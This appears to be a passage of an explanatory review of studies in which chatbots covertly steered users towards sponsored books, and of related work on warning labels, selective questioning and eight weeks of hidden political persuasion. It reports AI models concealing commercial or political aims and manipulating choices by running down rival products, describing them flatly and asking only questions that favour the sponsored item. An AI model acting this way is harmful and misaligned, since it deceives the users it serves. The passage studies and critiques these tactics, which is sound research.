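### Which tactics go with a sale

Concealment changed the chatbot's wording and also reduced its success. A mediation analysis estimates how much of the second change passes through the first. For each conversation, Salvi and colleagues calculated Δ<sub>k</sub>, the share of sponsored descriptions that used tactic k minus the share of unsponsored ones that did. They reversed the sign for tactics that run a book down, so a positive value always favours the sponsored book. Apart from extra terms for the model and the version of the shop, the equation they then fitted was

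Y = α + Σ<sub>k</sub> β<sub>k</sub>Δ<sub>k</sub> + ε

Y is 1 if the participant chose a sponsored book and 0 otherwise, α is a constant, and ε is whatever the equation leaves unexplained. The coefficient β<sub>k</sub> estimates how much likelier a sponsored choice becomes as Δ<sub>k</sub> goes from 0, where the chatbot treats all the books alike, to 1, where it uses the tactic entirely in favour of the sponsored ones. Only three tactics had a clear link with choices:

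- Caveats about rival books: 20.9 percentage points.
- Flat descriptions of rival books: 18.9 points.
- Linking the sponsored book to the reader's tastes: 11.8 points.

The total effect of concealment, τ, then splits into two parts:

τ = τ′ + Σ<sub>k</sub> a<sub>k</sub>β<sub>k</sub>

Here a<sub>k</sub> is how much concealment changed the use of tactic k, and τ′ is the part of the effect that the tactics don't account for. Concealment reduced the favouritism in flat descriptions by 34 points. This tactic therefore accounts for about 0.34 × 18.9, or 6, of the 20.5 points that the chatbot lost. All 11 tactics together account for 11.8 points. When the analysis also includes measures of length and style, less than 2 points remain unexplained.

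This doesn't prove that adding caveats to other books leads readers to choose the sponsored one, because Salvi and colleagues assigned people to versions of the shop, but the model chose its tactics during each conversation. If a reader asks about an obscure subject, for example, the catalogue may offer one suitable book and four poor matches. If the suitable book happens to be sponsored, the model may link it to the reader's request and add caveats to the others because it is the best match, and the reader may choose it for the same reason. The tactics would then be correlated with the choice even if the wording had no influence.

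The measures also overlap, since flat descriptions are usually short. In the analysis that included everything, no single tactic or feature of style had a statistically clear link with choices.

Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbot persuaded shoppers more by diminishing the alternatives than by praising the sponsored book. This is plausible, but their analysis had little chance of detecting an effect of praise. Nearly every sponsored book got strong praise and hardly any rival did, which left few conversations without that difference for comparison. A better test would assign the tactics at random, so that some readers saw only the praise and others only the caveats.

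The link with personalisation contrasts with the flood experiment, where mentioning people's jobs and hobbies made a neutral assistant less persuasive. Personal details may help only when they bear on the decision. A taste for slow mysteries is a reason to choose a particular book, but being a nurse has little to do with whether experts have exaggerated a flood risk.

### Satisfied customers who took the dollar

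Participants rated their overall experience from 1 to 5. Search averaged 3.85, while neutral chat and persuasion both averaged 4.16. Labelled and concealed persuasion averaged slightly less, at 4.03 and 4.08, but still clearly more than search. On the satisfaction scale, only neutral chat and plain persuasion scored clearly higher than search. In every version, people were about equally confident that their book would suit them and about equally likely to say they would read it within a month. A shop therefore couldn't tell from customer ratings that its chatbot was steering people.

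The share of people who kept their book did not differ clearly between versions. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbot had created "genuine conviction", because people it had merely pressured should have given up their books more readily. But in every version, more than 60 per cent of people preferred one dollar to their book, when the average price in the catalogue was $7.40, so most people can't have cared much about the book they chose. The published rates also combine people who chose sponsored books with people who didn't, which could hide a difference between the two groups.

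The researchers then revealed the purpose of the study and which books had been sponsored, and let everyone choose again between the book and the dollar. The share who kept the book fell by 1.2 percentage points with search, which could be chance, by 3.2 with neutral chat, and by 5.0 to 5.2 with the three persuasive chatbots. With plain persuasion, 26 of the roughly 152 people who had kept their book now took the dollar, and five switched from the dollar to the book.

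Salvi and colleagues call this reactance. It may be, but the study did not measure anger or a sense of lost freedom. An explanation that doesn't depend on those feelings also fits. A recommendation is some evidence that a book will suit the reader, and it loses that value when the reader learns that the chatbot would have promoted whichever book the draw picked. Neither account explains why the drop was as large among people who had seen the labels as among those who hadn't. Those who had seen them may have learned more from the full explanation than from the word "Sponsored".

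### One free book

The experiment covered one kind of product in a single session of typically about 11 minutes. The book was free, and the researchers asked participants not to look up books online. Someone buying a laptop would probably read reviews and compare prices, so a one-sided description would have less influence. On the other hand, real advertisers can target the people most likely to want a product, and people may trust an assistant more after using it for months.

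After collecting the data, the researchers found that they couldn't send the eBooks, so they paid each participant who had kept a book its retail price instead. Everyone had expected a real book when choosing, so this can't have affected the results.

The readers probably lost little, since the sponsored book was picked at random from the catalogue search results. In a real shop, a sponsored book might be worse or more expensive than the alternatives. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) cites earlier tests in which most of 23 models recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price when an operator gently nudged them to. OpenAI began piloting advertising in ChatGPT in January 2026, though an advertisement next to an answer is different from a model that argues for a product.

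### What labels can and cannot do

The rate of sponsored choices was 5.7 percentage points lower with the label and warning, a difference that could be due to chance. The 95 per cent interval runs from a fall of 15.2 points to a rise of 3.8, so a moderate benefit is possible. The rate fell for four of the five models, by about 10 points on average, but rose from 47.6 to 60.0 per cent for GPT-5.2. Perhaps GPT-5.2 promotes books more readily when the sponsorship is disclosed, which would hide some of the label's benefit. But with about 80 people per model, the rise may just be noise.

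What a label says matters a great deal. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* reports an experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) in which 1,500 adults in the United Kingdom talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. The table shows how far their support for the policy moved on a 100-point scale.

| What people saw | Shift towards the policy |
|---|---|
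| No label | 12.6 |
| A label saying the content was AI-generated | 13.1 |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 |

The first label added almost no information, since 98 to 99 per cent of participants in every group knew they were talking to an AI. The EU's AI Act has required this kind of disclosure from chatbots since August 2026. Disclosing the aim and instructions halved the effect. It also led people to rate the conversation as more manipulative, by 0.62 points on a seven-point scale, and the chatbot as colder, but it did not clearly make them angrier.

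The bookshop's warning also disclosed an aim, but it had a much smaller effect. Plain persuasion had raised sponsored choices to about 41 points above chance. Halving that increase would have lowered the rate by about 21 points, well outside the interval for the label's effect. One reason may be that the campaign's disclosure also revealed the chatbot's method and its orders to hide its purpose, which sounds worse than "Sponsored". The decisions also differed. People who doubt a campaign can keep their old opinion, but a reader who doubts a chatbot still has to choose a book, with little to go on except the descriptions on the screen.

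A warning can also change what people think of a chatbot without protecting them from it, so a regulator who measured only trust would wrongly conclude that the warning had worked. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. A banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong made it seem slightly less trustworthy and less objective. But the banner did not clearly change how right people felt they were, or how willing they were to apologise or make amends.

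A chatbot can steer people without making a claim that could be labeled as sponsored. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes a shopping assistant that does this through the questions it asks. To take an invented example, if the sponsored laptop has an excellent battery but is heavy, the assistant asks how much battery life matters and never mentions weight. The system that makes the final recommendation can then follow the customer's answers exactly and still pick the wrong laptop. The paper tests this in a simulation, so it doesn't show how often real shoppers would be steered this way.

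Customers can also act themselves. *Just Ask for a Table* reports that a request of about 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) for a table was enough to defeat sponsored recommendations in 12 models. This makes sense if flat descriptions of rivals are part of the problem, because a table describes every product under the same headings. A table would help less if the model invented the entries, and the customer has to suspect something to ask for one.

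### Eight weeks of covert political persuasion

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) found limits to the kind of quiet influence seen in the bookshop. They built their own chatbot platform, which 3,160 registered voters used for everyday purposes. After four weeks, the chatbot began arguing against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation, and it continued for eight weeks. Other users had an ordinary chatbot throughout, and some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

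Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on payments of $1,500 a month, that would be a shift of about 21 percentage points for the open conversation and about 1 point for the covert persuasion, though the 1-point shift could easily be zero.

The covert chatbot seldom had an opportunity to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of its users never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage it. But rarity can't fully explain the weak effect, because the estimated effect on people who did encounter the arguments was only 0.068 standard deviations, and users whose conversations offered more opportunities to raise the subject were no more persuaded. The remarks were also brief,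 with a median of 54 words about basic income in a covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

A bookshop's chatbot has none of these difficulties. Its users come for a recommendation, so every conversation is a chance to promote a sponsored book, and the chatbot describes every option they see. Most readers probably have no opinion of an unfamiliar novel, whereas the political chatbot had to argue against a view that most of its users already held. A small push can also decide which of five appealing books someone chooses, but it would barely change their support for a policy.

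Covert persuasion also hurt the platform slightly. Users of the covert chatbot were slightly more likely to feel that it was biased (by 0.12 standard deviations) and that it was trying to persuade them (by 0.13). They were also a little less willing to recommend it or keep using it, though they trusted it and used it about as much as other people did. Over months of use, a shopping assistant might lose customers as they noticed a pattern in its recommendations, or it might gain enough trust to sell them more. An experiment that followed shoppers for several weeks while they spent their own money could test which happens.
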